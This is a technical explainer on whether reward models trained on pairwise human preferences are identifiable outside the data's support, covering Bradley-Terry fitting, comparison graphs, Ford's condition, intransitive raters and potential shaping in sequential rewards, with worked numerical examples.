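# Identifiability of learned reward models outside the support of preference data

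## Reward models, paired comparisons and the meaning of support

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score a far larger number of answers that nobody compared. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made the first release of ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. The human choices determine some of the reward model's scores and the rest have another origin, which matters because developers rely on all of them.

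### From raters' choices to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater is a person, or sometimes a model, that judges which of two answers is better. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 paired comparisons. Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and a set of these records is called preference data. OpenAI's set covered about 33,000 prompts.

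Other developers collect the choices differently. Some interfaces allow ties, and an early one at Anthropic had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. In *Lecture 8*, a talk from a course on the subject, Lambert says that nearly everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training data therefore usually hold no direct record of how strongly a rater felt.

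Engineers build the reward model from a language model, called the base model. They replace its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. The base model may be purely pretrained or may already have had instruction training, as in OpenAI's case. The reward model starts with what the base model learned from its earlier text, and training on the preference data then adjusts it.

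The finished reward model can be used to train a second language model, called the policy, or to filter its answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. To filter answers without changing the policy, the developer can use best-of-n, which means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

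Both uses involve searching for high-scoring answers, and the search can find answers unlike any that raters saw. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Developers can also collect new comparisons from the improved policy and train again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons involved answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

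### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees both answers prefers y₁. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers y₁.

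The Bradley–Terry assumption fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as an example. The rest of this report concerns a separate problem, which arises even when raters follow the model exactly.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a record with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l (for "winner" and "loser"), the loss is

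L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and the training procedure minimises its average over the preference data. A reward model that puts the preferred answer two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that record. One that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13.

The scores enter the loss only through their difference. Take any function C(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

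(r(x, y_w) + C(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + C(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward leaves the loss unchanged, so only reward differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. If a reward model gives 3.1 to a recipe and 1.4 to a proof written for a different prompt, the raters' choices give no grounds for concluding that the recipe is better.

Adding a function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward is harmless in the usual applications. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function, and they prove that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy under the penalised objective, because C(x) adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy. Best-of-n is also unaffected, because it ranks answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift all their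 scores by a constant so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. C(x) can make a policy go wrong only if someone compares raw scores across prompts, which is a much smaller risk than having data that don't determine the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

### Identifiability and sampling error

Suppose raters see answers A and B to some prompt and prefer A 70% of the time. The true difference in scores is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard error of an estimate is roughly 0.22 with 100 independent choices and 0.02 with 10,000. This is ordinary sampling error, and more data of the same kind reduce it.

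Suppose the same prompt has a third answer, C, that no rater ever sees. A score of −50 for C fits all 10,000 choices as well as a score of +50 does, and both scores would fit equally well after a million more choices between A and B.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949, in the article that introduced the word "identification" to econometrics. He proposed assuming that the investigator knew the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asking what would still be uncertain. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, quotes the passage and notes that only stronger assumptions or a new sampling process that yields different data can address the remaining uncertainty.

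A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely under stated assumptions. Fang and colleagues define this for paired comparisons, and remark that much of the literature relies on the notion without defining it. They use a comparison graph, in which each point is an answer and a line joins two answers that raters compared. The scores are identifiable if no two different sets of scores imply the same choice probabilities for every joined pair. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, which violates the condition, so statisticians fix the constant by convention, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Whether that makes the scores identifiable depends on which lines the graph contains.

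### Support, and two ways of falling outside it

The support of preference data is the set of prompts and answer pairs that the data-collection process has a positive probability of showing to a rater. It depends on the process, not on the particular records collected. If a pair is in the support but missing from the data, the gap is due to sampling, and more data from the same process would eventually fill it.

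Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make the idea of support precise with the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair comes up for comparison, regardless of which answer wins. They show that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum of errors, one for each pair. Each error measures the gap between the raters' true choice probability and the reward model's, and its weight is the pair's frequency in the comparison distribution. A pair with zero frequency therefore has zero weight, and the reward model can assign it any probability without raising the loss. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent the right scores, minimising this loss recovers the true probabilities on essentially every pair that raters compare. The guarantee extends to other pairs only when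 their score differences can be found by adding up differences along a chain of comparisons.

An answer can be off-support because no rater ever sees it, like answer C above. This happens whenever the policy produces answers with a style, length or trick never used by the models that wrote the comparison answers.

Two answers can be off-support relative to each other even if raters have judged both, when no chain of comparisons links them. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, notes in its appendix that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Poems and code would normally answer different prompts, where C(x) already makes the comparison meaningless, but the same problem can occur within one prompt. For a request to explain recursion, for example,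 raters might compare verse explanations only with other verse and code examples only with other code. Adding five points to the score of every verse explanation would then leave the probability of every recorded choice unchanged, but best-of-n might switch from returning code to returning verse.

Raters have to judge an unseen answer itself. If two groups of answers are unlinked, raters only need to compare one verse explanation with one code example repeatedly, since this determines the offset between the groups.

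A language model that samples without truncation gives every possible string some probability, so strictly speaking hardly any answer is off-support. But an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of 33,000 prompts. Pukdee and colleagues therefore also define a graded quantity, connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the score differences that matter at test time. For any two scoring functions the network could represent, they divide the mean squared disagreement about score differences on the compared pairs by the variance of the disagreement on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. When it is close to zero, two reward models can nearly agree on everything the raters judged and still diverge on the test answers.

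### What fills the gaps

The classical theory of paired comparisons fits a free score for each player on a list, so a player who has never played has no rating. A reward model uses one network to score every string it receives, including answers that raters never compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives this difference as the reason why the classical theory does not carry over directly. Reward models have to score new answers because a table of scores for answers that raters had already ranked would be useless for training a policy.

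Many different functions fit the same preference data equally well, and training returns one of them. Whatever makes a learning procedure choose that one is called its inductive bias. This includes the network architecture, the optimisation algorithm and its settings, the number of passes over the data (usually one, according to Lambert), the random starting values of the new scoring layer, and the base model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the score as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and answer, 4,096 of them in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Preference data can identify the weights only in directions that change the score differences between compared answers.

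Where the raters' choices run out, inductive bias often extends them rather than simply replacing them. *ResponseRank* gives an example in which raters prefer a to b, and a third answer, c, closely resembles b. A smooth scoring function will tend to rank a above c as well. This ranking depends on both the raters' preference and the resemblance between b and c in the network's features, which come largely from the base model. It would be hard to attribute the ranking to one or the other.

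Inductive bias also affects the scores of answers within the support. Large preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with a single winner. Training on one such comparison alone would push the two scores apart without limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Smoothness and early stopping keep the gap finite, so its size depends partly on the training procedure.

### A weak and a strong claim

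Critics of reward models sometimes say that scores outside the data reflect the model's biases rather than the raters' preferences. This claim can mean two different things.

The weak form of the claim is that raters' choices do not determine off-support scores. This follows from the definitions if the scoring function can take any shape. The claim can fail under a strong enough assumption about that shape, of the kind Manski lists as a remedy, because comparisons among seen answers would then determine the scores of unseen ones. In that case, the dispute is about whether the assumption is justified.

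The strong form of the claim is that off-support scores express the base model's values rather than the raters'. "Values" here can only mean a steady tendency to score some kinds of content above others. The claim compares this tendency with the choices of particular raters, not with human values in general. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, say their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

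The weak form does not imply the strong one, because choices that fail to determine a score may still influence it heavily, as in the example of a, b and c. To support the strong form, an experimenter would need to change the base model while keeping the preference data fixed, and find that off-support scores move in a direction that matches some tendency of the new base model. The experimenter would also need to find that these scores hardly move when the raters change and the base model stays fixed. Scores that change when only the random seed changes reflect neither the raters' values nor the base model's.

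## Six answers to one prompt: what comparisons fix and leave free

Suppose one prompt has six possible answers, A to F, each with its own score, which can be any number whatever the other five are. This is the classical setting for paired comparisons, with no neural network and no features. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. They compare D and E only with each other and split evenly. No rater sees F. We assume for now that each of these three pairs has unlimited comparisons, so the percentages are exact.

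The comparison graph has three lines, A–B, B–C and D–E, so the answers form three unconnected groups: A, B and C; D and E; and F alone.

### The gaps that the data determine

Write a for the score of A, b for the score of B, and so on. If the three pairs come up equally often, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

L = ⅓ [ℓ(0.73, a − b) + ℓ(0.60, b − c) + ℓ(0.50, d − e)], where ℓ(p, g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

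Each term is smallest when σ(g) equals p, which means that the gap g equals log(p / (1 − p)). Therefore:

a − b = log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.995

b − c = log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

d − e = log(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Adding the first two gaps gives a − c = 1.400, and σ(1.400) is 0.80. The fitted model therefore predicts that raters would prefer A to C 80% of the time, although no one compared them. Equivalently, multiplying the odds of 2.70 to 1 for A over B by 1.5 to 1 for B over C gives about 4.06 to 1 for A over C.

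### The scores that the likelihood ignores

Three known gaps among six scores leave three free numbers, one for each group. One is the harmless constant C(x), which shifts all six scores equally. The two that matter are the shift of D and E together relative to A, B and C, and the score of F relative to A, B and C.

The formula for L shows why the data cannot determine either one. Adding 5 to both d and e leaves d − e at zero, and f does not appear in the formula. All three sets of scores below fit the choices perfectly.

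| A | B | C | D | E | F | Average loss | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.650 | A |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 5 | 5 | −50 | 0.650 | D and E |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −5 | −5 | 50 | 0.650 | F |

The loss stays at 0.650 because the raters are noisy, and no scores can lower it. A developer who picked the highest-scoring answer would get a different one from each row. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call a fitted probability "arbitrary" when best-fitting solutions exist for every value from 0 to 1. The probability that D beats A is arbitrary in this sense, and so is the probability that F beats any other answer.

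### How a tiny penalty ranks F above B

Software that fits such a model still has to return six numbers. It often does this by adding a small penalty on squared scores, λ(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²), to the fitting loss and minimising the total. As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalty's effect on the gaps that the data determine disappears, but it still determines whatever the data leave free.

Within each group, the penalty can only shift all the scores by the same amount, and the sum of squares is smallest when the group's scores average zero. With gaps of 0.995 and 0.405, A gets 0.80, B gets −0.20 and C gets −0.60. D, E and F each get 0. These scores are the first row of the table.

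F now outranks B and C, although no rater has seen F. Raters who hated F would have produced the same data. The ranking comes from the penalty alone, and making λ smaller does not weaken it. D and E outrank B and C for the same reason.

The problem remains without the penalty. If L is minimised by gradient descent with every score starting at zero, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The total for each group therefore never changes, and the procedure ends at the same six numbers. If the starting values are random instead, F keeps its starting value. If that value were 1.2, F would be in first place after any amount of training.

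### Ford's condition and infinite estimates

With a finite number of comparisons, even the estimates of the determined gaps can be wrong. Suppose raters compare A with B ten times and choose A every time. The total loss is 3.13 if the gap is 1, 0.067 if it is 5, and 0.00045 if it is 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum, and the estimated gap grows without bound.

In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. found the exact condition for avoiding this. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains that for every division of the answers into two nonempty groups, some answer in each group must beat some answer in the other at least once. In a graph with an arrow from each winner to the answer it beat, this means that a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. There is one best-fitting set of finite scores, up to the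 usual constant, if and only if this condition holds.

Hunter gives a short argument for the failure. The original Bradley-Terry formula uses strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. If one group wins every comparison against the rest, doubling the strength of everything in that group makes each of those wins more probable and doesn't change the probabilities of comparisons within either group. The likelihood therefore rises with every doubling.

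Ford's condition can hold even when one answer wins every comparison in a pair. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the results form a loop and the fit is finite, with all three scores equal. The six-answer example has no such loop, so a finite fit needs wins in both directions for both A–B and B–C, even if the aim is only to rank A, B and C. With ten comparisons of each pair, the chance that at least one pair is unanimous is about 5%. With thirty, it is below one in 10,000.

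With unlimited data, Ford's condition holds whenever the comparison graph is connected, provided raters are noisy, so that each answer in a compared pair has some chance of winning. Both answers will then eventually win, giving every line in the graph arrows in both directions. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that for a fixed set of answers the estimates then converge to the true scores as the number of raters grows.

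The number of comparisons needed depends on the graph and on how lopsided the pairs are. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, and they give a way to predict whether it will hold. They weight each line in the graph by how often raters compare the pair and by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer wins. This factor is 0.24 for a pair that splits 60 to 40 and about 0.01 for one that splits 99 to 1. From these weights they calculate λ₂, which is small when the graph nearly falls into separate pieces. If d answers have at least 2 log(d) / λ₂ comparisons in total, the chance that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√d. For 10,000 answers, that bound is 2%.

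Suppose one rater compares D with A once and prefers D. Before this comparison, the probability that D beats A was arbitrary. Afterwards, by Butler and Whelan's rules, the best fit puts it at exactly 1, although hardly anyone would be that certain after one choice. The fit also puts the probability that either D or E beats any of A, B and C at exactly 1.

Statisticians repair infinite estimates by adding a small fictitious number of wins, ε, to each side. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example in which object 1 beats object 2 in two of three meetings, object 4 beats object 3 in two of three, and object 1 wins its only meeting with object 4. An older method adds ε to every pair, including pairs that never met. It ranks object 2 above object 4 when ε = 0.1, but reverses them when ε = 0.5. Yan adds ε only to pairs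 that did meet, which keeps the order stable for values from 0.001 to 2. The size of the gap between objects 1 and 4 still depends heavily on ε, and the fitted probability that object 1 wins falls from 99.9% at ε = 0.001 to 60% at ε = 2. Yan also proves that this repair gives a unique answer only if the comparison graph is connected, so it would not determine F's score relative to the others.

### Does A really beat C 80% of the time?

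The prediction for A and C seems the most secure of those about unseen pairs, because a chain of comparisons connects the two answers. It also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, some parts of which matter more than others.

The exact distribution of raters' errors matters little here. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* derives the logistic formula by assuming a particular distribution for each rater's errors, and notes that Gaussian errors would give a different formula, Thurstone's model. Using Thurstone's model on the same data changes the predicted probability that A beats C from 80% to 81%.

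A weaker assumption still gives each answer one score, with noise from the same distribution for each, but does not specify the distribution's shape. Such models all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if raters prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of the two percentages. The data then give only a lower bound of 73%.

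The prediction can fail badly when raters disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose that 33% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 40% rank them C, A, B, and 27% rank them B, C, A. Each rater is consistent. Together, they prefer A to B 73% of the time (33 + 40) and B to C 60% of the time (33 + 27), exactly as in the example. But only the first group prefers A to C, so A wins 33% of those comparisons instead of the predicted 80%. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

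Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models, which developers also use as raters, depart from a single ordering. Seven open-weight models chose between pairs from sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, US cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). The models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than any single ordering with random noise could explain. The violations remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording of the question and the order of the options fixed.

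In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. When Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of several orderings, human choices on the same moral dilemmas came out as a mixture of about 2.6 orderings. Mixtures do not fully explain the violations, however. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit used a single ordering on three of the four tasks, although the transitivity test had rejected the hypothesis of a single ordering. The test also shows only that violations exist, not that a typical chain of comparisons is as misleading as the constructed crowd above.

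### What minimising the loss recovers

The recovery theorem of Pukdee and colleagues covers almost every pair that raters compare. It requires only that some set of scores fit those pairs.

The theorem guarantees little about pairs that raters have not compared, as the crowd with three rankings shows. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the scores 0.80, −0.20 and −0.60 reproduce both percentages exactly, so the theorem applies and its guarantee is met. But the prediction for A and C is wrong by 47 percentage points. No number of further A–B and B–C comparisons would reveal the error, because scores can always fit a chain without loops perfectly, whatever the raters are like.

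The Bradley-Terry assumption can be tested when the compared pairs form a loop. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. For this crowd they multiply to about 8.2, so adding the A–C pair would show that the assumption fails.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when the assumption fails, minimizing the same loss gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores even with unlimited data. The table shows this for the crowd with three rankings, whose true probability of preferring A to C is 33%.

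| Share of comparisons that are A–C | A | B | C | Fitted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.27 | 67% |
| One third | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.09 | 50% |

The remaining comparisons are split equally between A–B and B–C. The raters are the same in every row, but C moves from last place to narrowly first when all three pairs appear equally often. In that last row, the order matches the Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating another answer, which is 53.5% for C, 53% for A and 43.5% for B.

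In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the same sensitivity in a different application. A language model predicts which of twelve outcomes will follow when a simulated robot pushes an object, and a truthful judge says which of two described outcomes is closer to what happened. They cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fitted order follows the Borda count if pairs are drawn uniformly and preferences depend on something the learner cannot observe. When Shi and colleagues drew pairs mostly from the model's own predictions, the best-fitting order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

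Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data with 16 items. They built two sets of preferences with the same projection, one that followed Bradley-Terry and one that did not, and trained a small network on each. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8 for the preferences that followed Bradley-Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others, because the target scores could not reproduce those preferences exactly.

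They also find that the assumption is safe when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, because some set of scores then always reproduces the choice probabilities. Writing the preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks this independence, and the Bradley-Terry model may then fit poorly.

### Two answers per prompt

The six-answer example has more comparisons per answer than is typical in language-model training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts two uses of the same formula. In a public chatbot arena, people had compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating a separate score for each model works well there. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers have N/2 comparisons between them.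 To estimate N separate scores consistently from random pairs, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as N log N.

*ResponseRank* uses the MultiPref dataset, which has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct answers, or about two per prompt. Four people judged each comparison, which is more than usual. Even so, if each rater had a 73% chance of preferring one answer, all four would agree about 29% of the time, and whenever they did, the fitted gap for that prompt would be infinite.

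Ranking more answers does not solve this. When one of OpenAI's raters ranked nine answers, the top answer won all eight of its comparisons and the bottom answer lost all eight. A single ranking without ties always violates Ford's condition. If each answer had its own free score, the ranking would determine the order of the scores but not the size of any gap between them.

More importantly, every new answer from a policy is in the same position as F. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on information shared across prompts through features that answers have in common. For example, a preference for clear explanations on one prompt can affect the score of a clear explanation on another.

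Sharing features across prompts does not connect everything. The point *ResponseRank* makes about poems and code applies to features as well as to answers, because if raters never compare verse with code on any prompt, no prompt can link the two. Collecting stronger signals, such as how firmly a rater prefers one answer, may help to constrain the scores, but *ResponseRank* says that its own method has the same limitation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* suggests letting raters compare answers to different prompts, which adds lines to the graph that ordinary preference data never contain.

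## Comparing sequences of actions: which rewards remain undetermined

So far, each answer has been scored as a whole, but many systems act in steps. A robot makes one move after another, and a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often assume that each step has its own reward and that raters judge a sequence by the sum of these rewards. Comparisons then constrain only the sums, and many different step rewards can produce the same sums.

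### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to get from a hallway to an office, either directly or through a kitchen. The hallway, kitchen and office are states, the robot's choices are actions, and each move from one state to the next is a transition. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the transition from state s to state s′ under action a. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, such as a language model that chooses tokens.

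Going directly to the office earns 5. Entering the kitchen earns 2, and going from the kitchen to the office earns 4. Once in the office, the robot stays there and earns nothing more. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ of 0.9 multiplies the second reward by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. It is 5 for the direct route and 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 for the kitchen route, so the best policy goes through the kitchen.

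### Inverse reinforcement learning and potential shaping

The identifiability problem first arose with demonstrations, not comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that this problem has no unique solution. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell called the difficulty "degeneracy". A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell used a form of inductive bias to choose among them, picking the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones.

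In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had already described a family of changes to the reward function that never alter the best policy. They called it potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by the formula

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each state a number, its potential, which must be zero for states where the task has ended. Suppose the hallway has a potential of 3, the kitchen 10 and the office 0.

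| Transition | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 8 |
| Kitchen to office | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −6 |

The individual rewards are different, and one has changed sign. But the direct route now has a return of 2 and the kitchen route has 8 + 0.9 × (−6) = 2.6. Both have fallen by 3, the potential of the hallway, so the kitchen route is still better by 0.6. The kitchen's potential cancels because the first step adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9. On any path of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, so the return changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

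### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and their eventual use as functions of the reward function. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would generate, and let g(R) be what a developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. An invariance of f is a change to the reward function that leaves the data the same. The data are sufficient for the intended use if

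f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Ambiguity is harmless when this condition holds, because a developer gets the same best policy whichever reward function the training procedure returns. It is harmful when two reward functions fit the same data but have different best policies. Potential shaping is harmless for the robot as long as γ stays at 0.9. With γ at 0.5, the original rewards favour the direct route by 5 to 4, while the shaped rewards favour the kitchen by 5 to 2.

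*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that demonstrations under one discount factor can never guarantee the right policy under another, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. But Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity about the reward.

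### Comparing fragments and comparing whole routes

Skalse and colleagues assume that raters choose between sequences according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each sequence's score is its return multiplied by a known constant β, which sets how reliably raters pick the sequence with the higher return. They also assume unlimited comparisons of every pair of sequences in question, which rules out the unlinked groups of answers described in the previous section.

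If raters compare all possible fragments, meaning stretches of behaviour that can start anywhere and have any length, their choices determine the reward of every transition except those with zero probability in the environment. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. With β equal to 1, raters would prefer the step from kitchen to office to the empty fragment 98.2% of the time, so the step's reward is log(0.982 / 0.018) ≈ 4. If β were unknown, the choices would determine the rewards only up to a common scale factor.

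Fragment comparisons therefore rule out the shaped rewards in the table. Raters who compare only the first step would choose the kitchen over the office 5% of the time under the original rewards and 99.8% of the time under the shaped ones.

In practice, raters rarely compare a step with nothing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that datasets usually pair segments of equal length, and that adding a constant to every step's reward then leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The same shift can change the best policy. Suppose raters compare only single steps that the robot takes before reaching the office. Subtracting 1 from each reward doesn't affect their choices, but the direct route's return falls to 4 and the kitchen route's to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the best policy changes. Longer routes lose more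 because they include more steps. If the task never ended, every route would lose the same amount and the best policy would stay the same.

Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" in grid worlds where episodes could end at different times, unless they corrected for this shift. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes one correction, which adds 50 segment pairs with synthetic preference labels to each dataset.

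Comparisons of whole trajectories, which begin at a starting state and run to the end, leave more undetermined than comparisons of all fragments. Raters would prefer the kitchen route 65% of the time under both the original and the shaped rewards, because the difference in return is 0.6 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons leave exactly two things undetermined: potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions, which no possible path from a starting state includes. Neither affects the best policy in the environment where raters made the comparisons.

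### What the raters' mistakes reveal

In this theory, perfectly consistent raters can provide less information than inconsistent ones. If raters always choose the fragment with the higher return, their choices reveal the order of the returns but may not reveal the sizes of the differences.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. A consistent rater who sees the outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the rater's preferences cannot determine the best policy.

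Under Bradley-Terry, a rater sometimes picks the worse outcome, and how often depends on the difference in reward, so comparisons can in principle distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. With β equal to 1, a rater would pick safety over the prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over the prize of 9 about once in 8,100. Misclicks once in a thousand comparisons would hide this difference. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, raters would prefer the larger prize to safety 75% of the time and the smaller prize 71% of the time, and a few thousand comparisons could distinguish the two rates.

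Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. A rater who made mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of the gap in reward between two sequences, would reveal only how the sequences rank. In their analysis, standard kinds of data are generally enough to find the best policy in an unchanged environment, but noiseless comparisons are the main exception.

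### Totals for answers, not rewards for tokens

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far. Raters usually compare complete answers, so even unlimited comparisons determine only the differences between answers' total rewards, not how each total is divided among the tokens.

Two answers to the prompt "Is 91 prime?" both begin with "No", but one continues "it is 7 × 13" and the other "it is even". If the opening has a reward of 1, the correct explanation 2 and the false one −4, the totals without discounting are 3 and −3. Assigning a potential of 5 to the state after "No" adds 5 to the opening's reward and subtracts 5 from each explanation's. The three rewards become 6, −3 and −9, but the totals do not change. Comparisons of complete answers therefore cannot show whether raters gave credit for the opening or for the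 factorisation.

This is harmless if the policy trains on total scores, but it can be harmful if a developer uses token rewards to find the error in an answer or to decide which half-written answers to abandon. For example, an alternative opening with a running total of 2 would rank above "No" under the first set of rewards and below it under the second.

The function C(x) from the first section corresponds here to a potential on the prompt, which shifts the total reward of every answer to that prompt equally. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires all starting states to have the same potential because raters in their setting can compare trajectories with different starting states. In ordinary preference data, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own potential.

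For text, the theorems describe a best case because they assume that raters compare all possible answers. Any token can follow any other, so hardly any answer is impossible in the sense the theorems use. Unusual answers are outside the support of the preference data because raters never compare them.

Knox and colleagues note that comparisons of single replies also leave the discount factor undetermined. The best-known language-model applications treat a whole reply as one step, so the discount factor affects neither the comparison nor a single exchange. In a longer conversation, however, it determines how much a good outcome several replies later is worth.

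### When an impossible transition becomes possible

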